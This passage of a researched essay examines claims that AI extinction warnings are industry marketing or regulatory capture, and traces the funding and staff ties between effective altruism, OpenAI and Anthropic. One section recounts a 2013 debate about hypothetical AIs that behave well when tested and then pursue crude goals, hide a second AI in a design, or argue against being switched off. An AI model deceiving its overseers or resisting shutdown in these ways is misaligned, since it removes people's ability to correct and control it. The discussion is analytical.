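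Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. In their view, large AI companies would persuade governments that AI is so dangerous that only a few trusted firms should build it. *The psychology of AI doom* says that companies training large models have already pushed governments to put heavy burdens on competitors, including developers of open models, which anyone can download. If a safety rule cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would lose 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $20 million would have to close or sell itself.

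### Ball's and Marshall's objections

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball presents extinction by AI as a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else. His complaint goes beyond sales tactics. He thinks technology companies have spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men who build things the rest of us can't understand, and have made technical advance seem inevitable. Journalists then defer to those men about how dangerous their inventions are. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only express astonishment. Ball would rather challenge how the industry frames the subject than argue about probabilities.

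Ball also writes that Coxon and Hubinger said nothing new. His examples of earlier warnings are Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, Stephen Hawking's prophecies and a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. None of these people ran an AI company, so Ball's history counts against the idea that the industry invented the story. The wish to sell AI may still explain why the public was hearing it from company researchers in 2026. Ball doesn't accuse the researchers of lying, since he thinks they have come to believe their own myth.

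He is right that building language models doesn't make someone an authority on whether civilisation will survive. But anyone who thinks Hubinger's 10% is badly wrong has to show why, and a history of who promoted the idea can't show that.

Josh Marshall, who founded the political news site Talking Points Memo, was more suspicious of a community than of corporate marketing. *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, which the site published on 17 September, calls the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism a mixture of absurd ideas. Marshall was troubled that so many people predicting catastrophe came from these circles. Coxon had spent formative years among rationalists in London. But Marshall added that the absurdity of the ideas wouldn't prove that AI was safe.

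Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* followed on 6 October. In it, Marshall found it bizarre that an industry could call its product essential and inevitable while also saying it had a significant chance of killing everyone within a few years. He observed that the same overlapping groups were everywhere among both the people developing AI and those warning about it.

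A friend objected that strange believers could still be right, and sent Marshall a report by the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US government. He liked its main proposals, establishing that new systems are safe before building or releasing them and giving public institutions a say. He pointed out that governments already control munitions and some kinds of cryptography, and said people high up in the industry had told him they were making decisions that belonged to the public. But he found that the report's citations led overwhelmingly to Bostrom, William MacAskill, Yudkowsky, Toby Ord and the institutes around them. He concluded in Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* that he did not trust these people and did not know whom to trust instead.

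If Marshall is right about the citations, ten reports that rely on the same few authors deserve little more weight than those authors do. This objection assumes that the authors are sincere, so it is almost the opposite of the claim that the warnings are marketing. Karpf (2026) writes in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the warnings aren't "just marketing hype", because the people in the labs believe them, but that this gives nobody else a reason to.

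### Experts with no company to promote

On 15 October the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, called the marketing, distraction and capture stories all "clearly false". He gave three arguments, the first being that experts with no ties to the big companies are as concerned as those who work there.

His main evidence is a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would either wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority. The wording also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose power, and a researcher who answered 10% still thought such an outcome unlikely.

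Alexander doesn't give the survey's response rate, which matters because worried people may be more willing to answer. Suppose the organisers had invited 8,000 researchers. If half of the 1,580 who replied, or 790 people, gave a chance of 10% or more, the share among everyone invited could be as low as 10%, if none of those who didn't reply agreed, or as high as 90%, if all of them did, though it would probably be well inside that range. Even at 10%, hundreds of researchers, most of them outside the companies, take the danger seriously, so corporate publicity can't be the whole explanation.

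The figures don't show that academics are just as concerned as company staff, because they don't compare the two groups. They don't fully dispel Undark's suspicion either, because it extended to AI scientists in general, and academics also gain if people think their field is important.

Alexander also points to the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. Yoshua Bengio turned to activism the same year and said he regretted his life's work. Yann LeCun, the only one of the three with a company to promote, now runs an AI business worth $3 billion and dismisses the danger. Three people are a tiny sample, though, and Hinton was a Google employee until he resigned.

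Other people gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone. Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to start a nonprofit, later said the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level was "50/50".

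These departures are strong evidence of sincerity, because people are unlikely to give up a fortune to advertise a former employer. They are much weaker evidence against Marshall's argument, since Christiano was an early effective altruist and Coxon had been a rationalist. The survey and the examples of Hinton and Bengio are better evidence against it.

### What Amodei said in 2013

Alexander's second argument is that company leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. His first example is a 62-page transcript of a conversation Amodei took part in on 27 October 2013. According to MIRI (2014), Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. The other two guests were Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and MIRI described all three as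 members of the effective altruism community. OpenAI did not yet exist, and Amodei had no AI product to sell.

Karnofsky had called the meeting because the three guests kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad. According to the transcript, which Open Philanthropy published, Amodei argued against Yudkowsky for most of the conversation but accepted some of his premises. He agreed that someone could build an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, and that in some mathematical sense most possible AIs would be like that. He also agreed that predicting and constraining the behaviour of a general AI would be far harder than building a Mars rover, and he spoke of "potentially world-ending AIs".

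One of their disagreements was about an AI that seems to make people happy but aims only at smiles. It behaves well in ten thousand trials, because at first it can get smiles only by making people happy. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the world in smiley faces. Amodei thought this AI was very strangely written, because it would have to understand a great deal about happiness to make people smile, yet its designers had given it an absurdly crude goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, but the programmers would have misunderstood the AI, because they had watched its behaviour without knowing its goal.

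Amodei also suggested that many dangerous systems would fail before they could do harm. An AI trained in a virtual world, for example, might escape but misunderstand the real one too badly to accomplish much. If so, there might be "some correlation" between being safe and working at all. Yudkowsky answered that an AI has to work to be safe, but that working doesn't guarantee safety.

The two differed most over whether people could see what an AI was thinking. Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI to design a facility for curing malaria and getting a plan that hid a second, small AI under a label such as "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei expected people to catch this by asking the first AI what would happen with and without the extra part, because the two predictions would eventually diverge. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could follow the AI's explanations. When he imagined an AI claiming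 that the Earth would be destroyed in 19 years if people switched it off, Amodei said they should switch it off anyway, unless they had very high confidence in its values and honesty.

Amodei was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about institutions too. He and Karnofsky thought it would be fairly easy to get people to act on safety once they saw a danger. Amodei pointed out that NASA took asteroids seriously, and he believed that the Pentagon's research agency had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Yudkowsky thought governments could not understand AI. Amodei said that "Friendly AI", the research that MIRI existed to do, "might deserve to be taken seriously or it might not".

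Alexander is right that Amodei was discussing AI that could end the world years before he could profit from the subject, but wrong to describe this as the same warning he gave later. Amodei gave no estimate of the danger in 2013 and questioned several of the main reasons for expecting it. He became more alarmed later, as the technology improved and as his career moved into AI. The transcript doesn't show how much each change contributed.

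### What he said in 2017

By July 2017 Amodei was working at OpenAI, and his concerns were closer to those he expresses now. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that Alexander quotes, he said that he mainly worked on safety, in a team that was then just himself and Christiano, with a third person about to join. They also spent some time on how AI organisations could cooperate with one another and with policymakers. Amodei feared a race in which competitors would neglect safety to get ahead, and hoped that newcomers to the field could be brought to cooperate.

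Jeff Kaufman spoke to Amodei the same month and published notes on the technical side of the worry in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017). Researchers had become good at building systems that make predictions and choose actions. They had much less practice at giving systems complicated goals, because the goal in a game like Go is easy to state. If very capable AI arrived before they had that practice, they might get its goals wrong. Amodei thought the risk was much higher if very capable AI needed only larger versions of existing methods, since researchers would have less time to catch up.

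His group was already working on one remedy, in which people watched pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour and chose the better one. The researchers then trained a second model to predict these choices, so that people had to judge only the pairs for which the prediction was uncertain.

Kaufman asked why altruists should support such work when companies also wanted systems that did as they were told. Amodei answered that safety research was somewhat useful in the short run but more useful in the long run, so companies would tend to do too little of it. He also wanted safety research to be worth doing for its immediate uses alone, which would keep it tied to practical results. That is sensible advice for researchers, but it makes motives hard to tell apart, because a company could fund the same project out of fear or to improve its product.

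By 2017 Amodei's views resembled his later warnings, but this evidence has a different weakness from the transcript, because an AI laboratory was already paying him. Still, he was talking to people who wanted to reduce the risk, an odd audience for a sales pitch.

Alexander also cites a more persuasive story about OpenAI, which the New Yorker reported. Amodei recruited Page Hedley in 2017 as the company's adviser on policy and ethics. Hedley, who had previously practised public-interest law, gave executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps by forming a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, didn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how they could raise more money and win. If talk of catastrophe had been a commercial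 strategy, Brockman would presumably have known about it.

### Whether the plot would be foolish

Alexander's third argument is that such corporate plots would be "incredibly dumb". The argument works best against the claim that the warnings are advertising. Kayser-Bril's comparison with cigarette makers helps Alexander, because those companies tried to create doubt about the harm their product did, whereas AI companies announce that theirs could do far worse. These warnings give governments a reason to restrict the companies and employees a reason to resign. A company that wants to look powerful could publicise what its models can do without warning that they are dangerous.

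Talk of extinction may increase interest in present harms as easily as reduce it. Ball suggests that Coxon's posts had such an effect because people were already uneasy about what AI was doing to their lives. To show that the warnings distract people, a critic would need evidence that attention to discrimination or lost jobs fell as attention to extinction rose.

The argument that the strategy would be foolish is a weaker defence against the charge of regulatory capture. A rule that burdens every developer can still benefit the one best able to afford it, so a large company could rationally ask for it. In the United States this approach had achieved little by the end of September, when the Trump administration was attacking people who wanted regulation. But that doesn't prove that no company planned it, because executives can misjudge politics.

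### Sincere fear and convenient remedies

Companies can profit from a fear they didn't invent, and their interests can affect which remedies they favour even if nobody is lying. Someone who is afraid of powerful AI might conclude that nobody should build it, that governments should control it, or that careful companies should build it first. People who hold the third view are the most likely to found an AI company or stay at one, so their sincerity is little evidence that they have chosen the right remedy.

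In his September essay, Amodei proposed that the top companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to their models and training, and agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. He also wanted government regulation. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, considers these measures "relatively toothless" and sees no real sign that Anthropic is slowing its own development. Amodei's 2017 worry about a race is one reply, since a company that slows down alone may only let a less careful one take the lead.

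Legum's criticism also fits poorly with the regulatory capture argument, because ineffective rules wouldn't keep competitors out. But a limit on the pace of progress that applied equally to every company would tend to preserve their current ranking, and Anthropic is near the top.

Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. For instance, a company that withholds a model on the grounds that criminals might misuse it also stops independent researchers from examining it and rivals from building on it, whether the company is motivated by fear or profit.

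In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026) applies a similar criticism to Alexander himself. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that people who think their AI company is endangering the world should quit and explain why to governments and the media. Alexander opposes it. According to Buterin, he wants to keep open a plan in which the more responsible companies build very powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin doesn't question Alexander's motives. But he thinks that in practice the plan is "basically the exact same thing" as the openly domineering one he attributes to a technology entrepreneur, because in both, people who consider themselves the good side race to build the dangerous technology first.

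A better test of self-interest is what a proposal would require of the company making it. Anthropic would be worse off if outside inspectors could delay its next model, but it would benefit from a licence so expensive that only the present leaders could get one. Critics can check a proposal's terms whatever they think of Amodei's sincerity.

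## Ties of money and staff between effective altruism and AI companies

The effective altruism movement helped two of the AI companies whose products many of its members fear. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Four years later a group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, and several of their first investors were donors close to the movement.

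### The OpenAI grant

According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the grant paid $10 million a year for three years and bought no shares. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work, and Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this broader grant because it mainly wanted a say in how OpenAI handled safety. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that worked mostly on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

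When OpenAI launched, it stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought safety might require keeping some breakthroughs secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement with OpenAI and considered its leaders "highly value-aligned with us".

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In August 2017 it generally stopped publishing disclosures of such conflicts of interest, which made its later grants harder for readers to judge.

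OpenAI's backers had announced $1 billion in funding, but OpenAI said in 2024 that it had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If the total was about $135 million, Open Philanthropy's grant made up more than a fifth of it. OpenAI would probably have survived without the grant because it already had other rich supporters. The movement's approval may have helped it in other ways, for instance by making it a respectable place for people worried about AI to work.

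### Anthropic's early investors

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year that Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, founded Anthropic with her brother Dario and others. Dario had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and Daniela its vice president of safety and policy. At least nine more OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

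Anthropic (2021) announced its first $124 million in funding on 28 May. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested. In April 2022, when it had around 40 staff, Anthropic announced another $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried led that round, and Tallinn and two of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, took part. After Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, its administrators sold its Anthropic shares to repay creditors.

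The two rounds came to $704 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic raised when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Shultz notes that the company's largest private investors now reportedly include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and well-known venture capital firms. The early money still mattered out of proportion to its size, because it paid for Anthropic's research before the company had a product to sell.

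Tallinn and Moskovitz are also the main donors behind two of the largest funders of AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving. By the estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, those two funders supplied about $435 million of the roughly $550 million that went to the field in 2025. Nearly four-fifths of the money therefore came from organisations whose main donors had invested in Anthropic. That doesn't show that either man steers grants to protect his investment. Coefficient Giving also has less motive to do so, because it has promised to give any equity from its AI investments to the Against Malaria Foundation.

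### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who made the decision had links to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The other two were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the entrepreneur Adam D'Angelo.

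More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and he returned to OpenAI within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board. The employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, because investors were preparing to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

There is little evidence that Altman's dismissal was an effective altruist coup over safety, as many commentators described it. A law firm hired by OpenAI to investigate concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Toner, who had no reason to protect the company, also emphasised honesty, saying that Altman had withheld information for years and that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. The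 explanations based on safety and trust overlap, since directors can't oversee safety if the chief executive misleads them.

Open Philanthropy had wanted influence over OpenAI's governance, but when two directors from its wider circle tried to remove the chief executive, staff and investors defeated them in less than a week. Their board seats gave them much less power than their formal authority suggested.

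### Karnofsky's and Carlsmith's moves to Anthropic

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he liked Carnegie partly because it was "well outside my usual network". In early 2025 he moved to Anthropic. His wife is the company's president, according to eNCA.

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith followed him. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls joining the funder full time in 2019 and coming to lead the team that examined its beliefs about AI. Early on, the team summarized what it was testing as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". It tried to publish its reasoning in enough detail that someone who didn't trust the staff could check it, as GiveWell did for bed nets. At Anthropic, Carlsmith went to work on the document,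 sometimes called a constitution, that sets out how the company's model Claude should behave.

Two moves don't amount to a general migration, but Carlsmith himself considers such a migration a real problem. He warns that Anthropic's recruitment from the AI safety community could lead people there to think alike, become reluctant to criticise the company, or depend too much on one institution's success.

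### What the founders' pledges put at stake

In a January 2026 essay on AI's risks, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth from the company. He argued that people who become rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects, and he feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Anthropic repeated the pledge in its October filing.

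The founders would keep control even after fulfilling the pledge. Sataua explains that they together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a joint company, and that a founder stays in it by keeping 2% of their original shares. Each could give away the other 98% and still help decide those votes. A separate trust limits their power somewhat because it can appoint most of the board.

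If a founder keeps the pledge, more of the gain from a higher share price goes to charities and less to the founder. The founders own about 1.69 billion shares, so each $1 fall in the share price reduces the pledge by about $1.35 billion. The company's Public Benefit Fund also depends on the share price. Canelakes reports that the board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for each 50% rise in value, starting at about $124.50 a share.

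If Anthropic stopped developing more powerful models and its share price halved from $83, the founders' $112 billion pledge would lose about $56 billion. At GiveWell's figure of $5,500 a life, that money could have saved around ten million people, though the cost per life would certainly rise with so much to spend. An effective altruist at Anthropic could therefore oppose a pause for unselfish reasons. But with about 8 billion people alive, a pause would save as many lives in expectation if it cut the chance of extinction by only 0.13 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance above 10%, the donations are a poor reason to keep going, though people can get such sums wrong when the answer suits them.

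### Critics who say the movement helped build what it fears

*Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022) appeared in the technology magazine Wired in November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt. In it, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru wrote that the movement was driving AI research and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems". By her account, Google had fired her and a colleague over a paper on the dangers of ever larger language models.

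Gebru argues that effective altruists think artificial general intelligence is probably inevitable, so they try to make it beneficial, and rich donors fund companies that promise to do so. In her account, one of those companies, OpenAI, set off a race to build bigger language models when it released GPT-3 in 2020. The resulting systems, she says, produce hateful text and disinformation that mostly harm marginalised people. Gebru adds that the money also shapes research. For example, FTX's Future Fund had sponsored a workshop at a leading AI conference that advertised $100,000 in prizes for the best papers, an amount she had not seen in any academic field.

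The grant to OpenAI and the early investments in Anthropic support the middle of this argument. The beginning is weaker. Gebru's list of billionaires includes Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, who had both spoken at the movement's conferences, but that doesn't show that effective altruism led them to fund OpenAI. Two of her examples of reckless competition also began with other companies. Meta took down the public demonstration of its model Galactica after three days, and OpenAI dropped its limits on generating realistic faces after the start-up Stability AI called them "paternalistic". Ordinary competition for customers would probably have produced some kind of race. Effective altruists may have made it start sooner or go faster, and that is still a serious charge because they wanted more time.

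Émile Torres, a philosopher and longstanding critic of effective altruism, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), an article in Torres's own newsletter. Torres expects the company's share sale to send the movement billions, and sees Bankman-Fried as a warning. William MacAskill persuaded Bankman-Fried to earn money in order to give it away, and later tried to interest Musk in buying Twitter with him.

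The phrase describes the Anthropic of 2021 fairly accurately, because so many of the founders, early staff and funders had connections to the movement. It fits the company of 2026 less well. Anthropic now answers to public shareholders, and its first local grants went to a food bank and a winter shelter, not to charities that effective altruists had ranked. But the founders still hold half the votes, so their beliefs matter more than the number of investors would suggest.

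Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have let themselves get too close to AI companies and are too ready to let AI take charge of the future. He would rather see humanists lead. The article appeared on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, in AI Frontiers, a magazine backed by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Williams wants someone to stop the industry and doubts that effective altruists can. Gebru, who considers an AI apocalypse hypothetical and a distraction from present harm, would hardly accept his reasons for wanting new leadership.

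Tallinn's and Moskovitz's shareholdings support the first half of Williams's claim. Whether the second half is true depends on which effective altruists he means. For example, MacAskill wants more people to study whether AI systems could deserve rights, but someone can take that question seriously without wanting AI to govern anyone.

Gyauch-Lewis (2026) contends that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. The article, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, appeared in October in The New Republic, a left-wing American political magazine.

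Two of Anthropic's founders were interested in effective giving years before they had fortunes to justify. Pollard reports that Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, as doctoral students, spent a car journey discussing how to find the charities that could do the most good. Kaplan later joked, "We had so much largesse to, sort of, disperse." Such views can still become a convenient defence of wealth acquired later, and a pledge that leaves the founders in control does little to address a complaint about oligarchy.

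Alice Crary, who had already criticised the movement's approach to charity, applied a similar argument to philosophers in an April 2026 talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (Crary, 2026). She said that longtermism launders the reputation of AI companies by presenting the creation of artificial general intelligence as humanity's most important philanthropic project, and that admiring billionaires often fund the institutes that promote longtermism. One is the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped to found and to which Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave $650 million in 2021.

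Crary is right that the money has helped a few philosophers reach a very large audience. But her example also counts against her. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, funded by donors from the technology industry, organised the best-known open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, the work that, in her account, longtermism exists to excuse.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

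Carlsmith thinks there is at least a one-in-ten chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's future. He says Anthropic has a serious chance of causing or contributing to such a disaster, and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He took a job at Anthropic because he thought it might be the best way for him to help.

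He first compares the industry with and without Anthropic. A company at the forefront can do some things better than outsiders, such as showing how to test for dangerous abilities, sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting suitable regulation. He thinks these benefits outweigh the harm Anthropic does by intensifying the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

Carlsmith adds that his decision doesn't depend entirely on this comparison, because one person's work can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall, much as a doctor can help patients in a badly run prison. He also supports restraints on AI development, but sees many of them as ways to gain time for safety research, which somebody still has to do. Some of that research is easier with access to the most advanced models.

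He admits that his case is weaker if the worst danger comes from AI systems that ignore their instructions, because better instructions for Claude would then achieve little. He also admits that by joining, he adds to the concentration of safety researchers at one company, which worries him.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. Less careful companies might dominate, or one fewer competitor might have left everyone more time. Anyone who thinks their employer is more responsible than its rivals can also make the argument for cautious insiders. Open Philanthropy relied on a version of it in 2017, when it trusted OpenAI's leaders to share its values. Within about four years, some of the people it knew best there had left to start a competitor, and two years after that, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive for a lack of candour. The argument would be stronger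 if its supporters said in advance what kind of failure would make them leave. Carlsmith does say he would leave if he found he could no longer write publicly as he wants to.

Readers on LessWrong pressed him hardest about money. One asked why a person who helps judge Claude's constitution should stand to lose a fortune if he concludes that further training or release is unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that he couldn't remember thinking about his shares when he argued inside the company for something that would cost it money, and that his friends and his status biased him far more. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them.

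Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real, which concedes the critics' point about incentives. He wrote that refusing the shares would go far towards removing it, but that the sum was too large to turn down casually. He wanted some of the money for donations and some for security, freedom and family. He decided to accept the shares for the time being and to reconsider once he knew the job better.

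### Whether Anthropic's leaders are effective altruists

Dario Amodei said on a New York Times podcast in 2023 that he did not consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", didn't identify with the term and had the impression it was a bit outdated. Shultz, who quotes both statements, finds them absurd.

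The New York Times traced Dario's interest in effective altruism to 2008, when he became involved with GiveWell. In a 2010 post on GiveWell's blog about deciding where to give $10,000, he estimated that an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. He had taken Giving What We Can's pledge as a student, and in 2014 MIRI described him as a member of the effective altruism community. In 2017, Daniela and Karnofsky's wedding website described the couple as "both excited about effective altruism". Some of the other founders also showed a strong interest in the movement when they lived together in San Francisco. Scribner reports that Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

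Dario's statement is compatible with this record. He rejected a label but admitted sympathy with the ideas, and people can leave a movement. According to the caption of AFP's photograph of him on eNCA, he denied "any link", which would be untrue, but his 2023 remark was much narrower. Daniela's statement is harder to defend. She may well not use the term, but her claim to lack expertise is misleading, because she is married to a co-founder of GiveWell who also ran the movement's largest funder for years.

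Both had a reason to distance themselves from effective altruism. They were speaking after the collapse of FTX, whose founder had led Anthropic's second round of investment, and the association had become embarrassing. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes many people with less to lose also distancing themselves. The founders' denials are therefore weak evidence of which of the movement's ideas they still hold.

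### What would show that the ties changed conduct

A conflict of interest gives someone a reason to act badly, but it is not evidence that they did. Three kinds of conduct would be worth checking.

A funder whose main donor had invested in Anthropic might turn down groups that campaign against the company. Published grants can't show whether this happens, because they leave out rejected applicants. An investigator would have to check whether critics of Anthropic were rejected more often than equally promising groups that don't criticize it. Bringing back public disclosure of personal relationships would make this comparison much easier.

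People who join an AI company may stop criticizing it. Carlsmith needs Anthropic's approval only for writing about his own work there, and he agreed to keep its communications staff informed about his other writing on AI. He also said he wouldn't feel obliged to object publicly whenever he disagreed with the company. His published estimate of the danger is evidence that he hasn't been silenced, although he wrote it before he started. A fair test would compare what he and others publish over several years after joining with what they wrote before.

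Jacob Coxon's resignation is evidence that the prospect of shares doesn't silence everyone. Coxon left two months before his equity vested, according to *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). Goertzel, an AI researcher who is hostile to the movement, sees the resignation as part of a media campaign but accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. Evan Hubinger backed Coxon in public while still working at Anthropic. Employees who decided to say nothing are much harder to count than those who spoke out.

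**Positions on a pause.** In an interview quoted under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Karnofsky said that no particular level of AI ability would make him stop. Speaking for himself, he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of trying to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether a pause might persuade governments and rivals to act, or whether they might laugh and carry on. That is a sensible question, but answering it takes political judgement, which a financial interest could affect without the person noticing.

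Carlsmith supports the right kind of global ban on superintelligence until people understand far better how to build it safely. When a reader asked why he hadn't signed a public statement calling for a ban, he said he was unsure about its demand for strong public support and might still sign. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed it, so working for an AI company doesn't rule out signing.

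Comparing shareholders' views with everyone else's would prove little, because people who think an AI company does good are more likely to join one. Following the same people over time would be more informative, and will be possible once Anthropic's staff are free to sell their shares. If those who sell become more willing to support a pause than colleagues who began with similar views and kept their shares, money has probably been influencing their judgement.

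## The charge that effective altruists run a campaign against the AI industry

The Trump administration and its allies accuse effective altruists of trying to hold the AI industry back. They say a few rich donors pay for a network of think tanks, advisers and campaigners who frighten the public and push for regulation. Other critics think effective altruists are too close to AI companies to restrain them. Both groups of critics cite many of the same grants and friendships.

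### Funded advisers in Washington

Politico examined the movement's influence on AI policy in October 2023, and Lazzaro (2023) summarised its findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, who was leading the Senate's work on AI, relied mainly on three other senators, each of whom had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Another fellow, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or the federal government.

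The critics in Politico's report feared that the fellows would *help* the industry, by drawing Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner. Lazzaro called the influence covert, which is only partly fair. Open Philanthropy had advertised publicly for applicants and named congressional and executive offices among the possible hosts. One of its grant pages lists $2,869,940 for the 2022 group. But a voter reading about a Senate bill could not easily have learned who was paying the senator's adviser.

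One series of grants and jobs nearly connects Open Philanthropy to a bill. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places fellows of this kind, got its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, one Horizon fellow worked for Senator Jim Banks, a Republican. During that time, Banks's office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's wrote letters raising concerns about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would let American customers buy the most advanced chips ahead of foreign ones.

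Banks's office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill, so that last connection is unconfirmed. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions and that the host office directs each fellow's work. It has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments and burdensome regulation. The evidence shows shared funding and a deliberate effort to supply Congress with technology advisers, but not that anyone told the advisers what to recommend. A funder may still be able to influence policy by helping to decide which experts Congress hears from.

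There is more direct evidence of coordination between two think tanks. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had been coordinating with at least one other group, the Center for a New American Security. Both had received money from Open Philanthropy, the institute through Rethink Priorities. The claim rests on one anonymous source, and the article doesn't say what the two were coordinating on. Think tanks that want the same policy often work together, whoever funds them.

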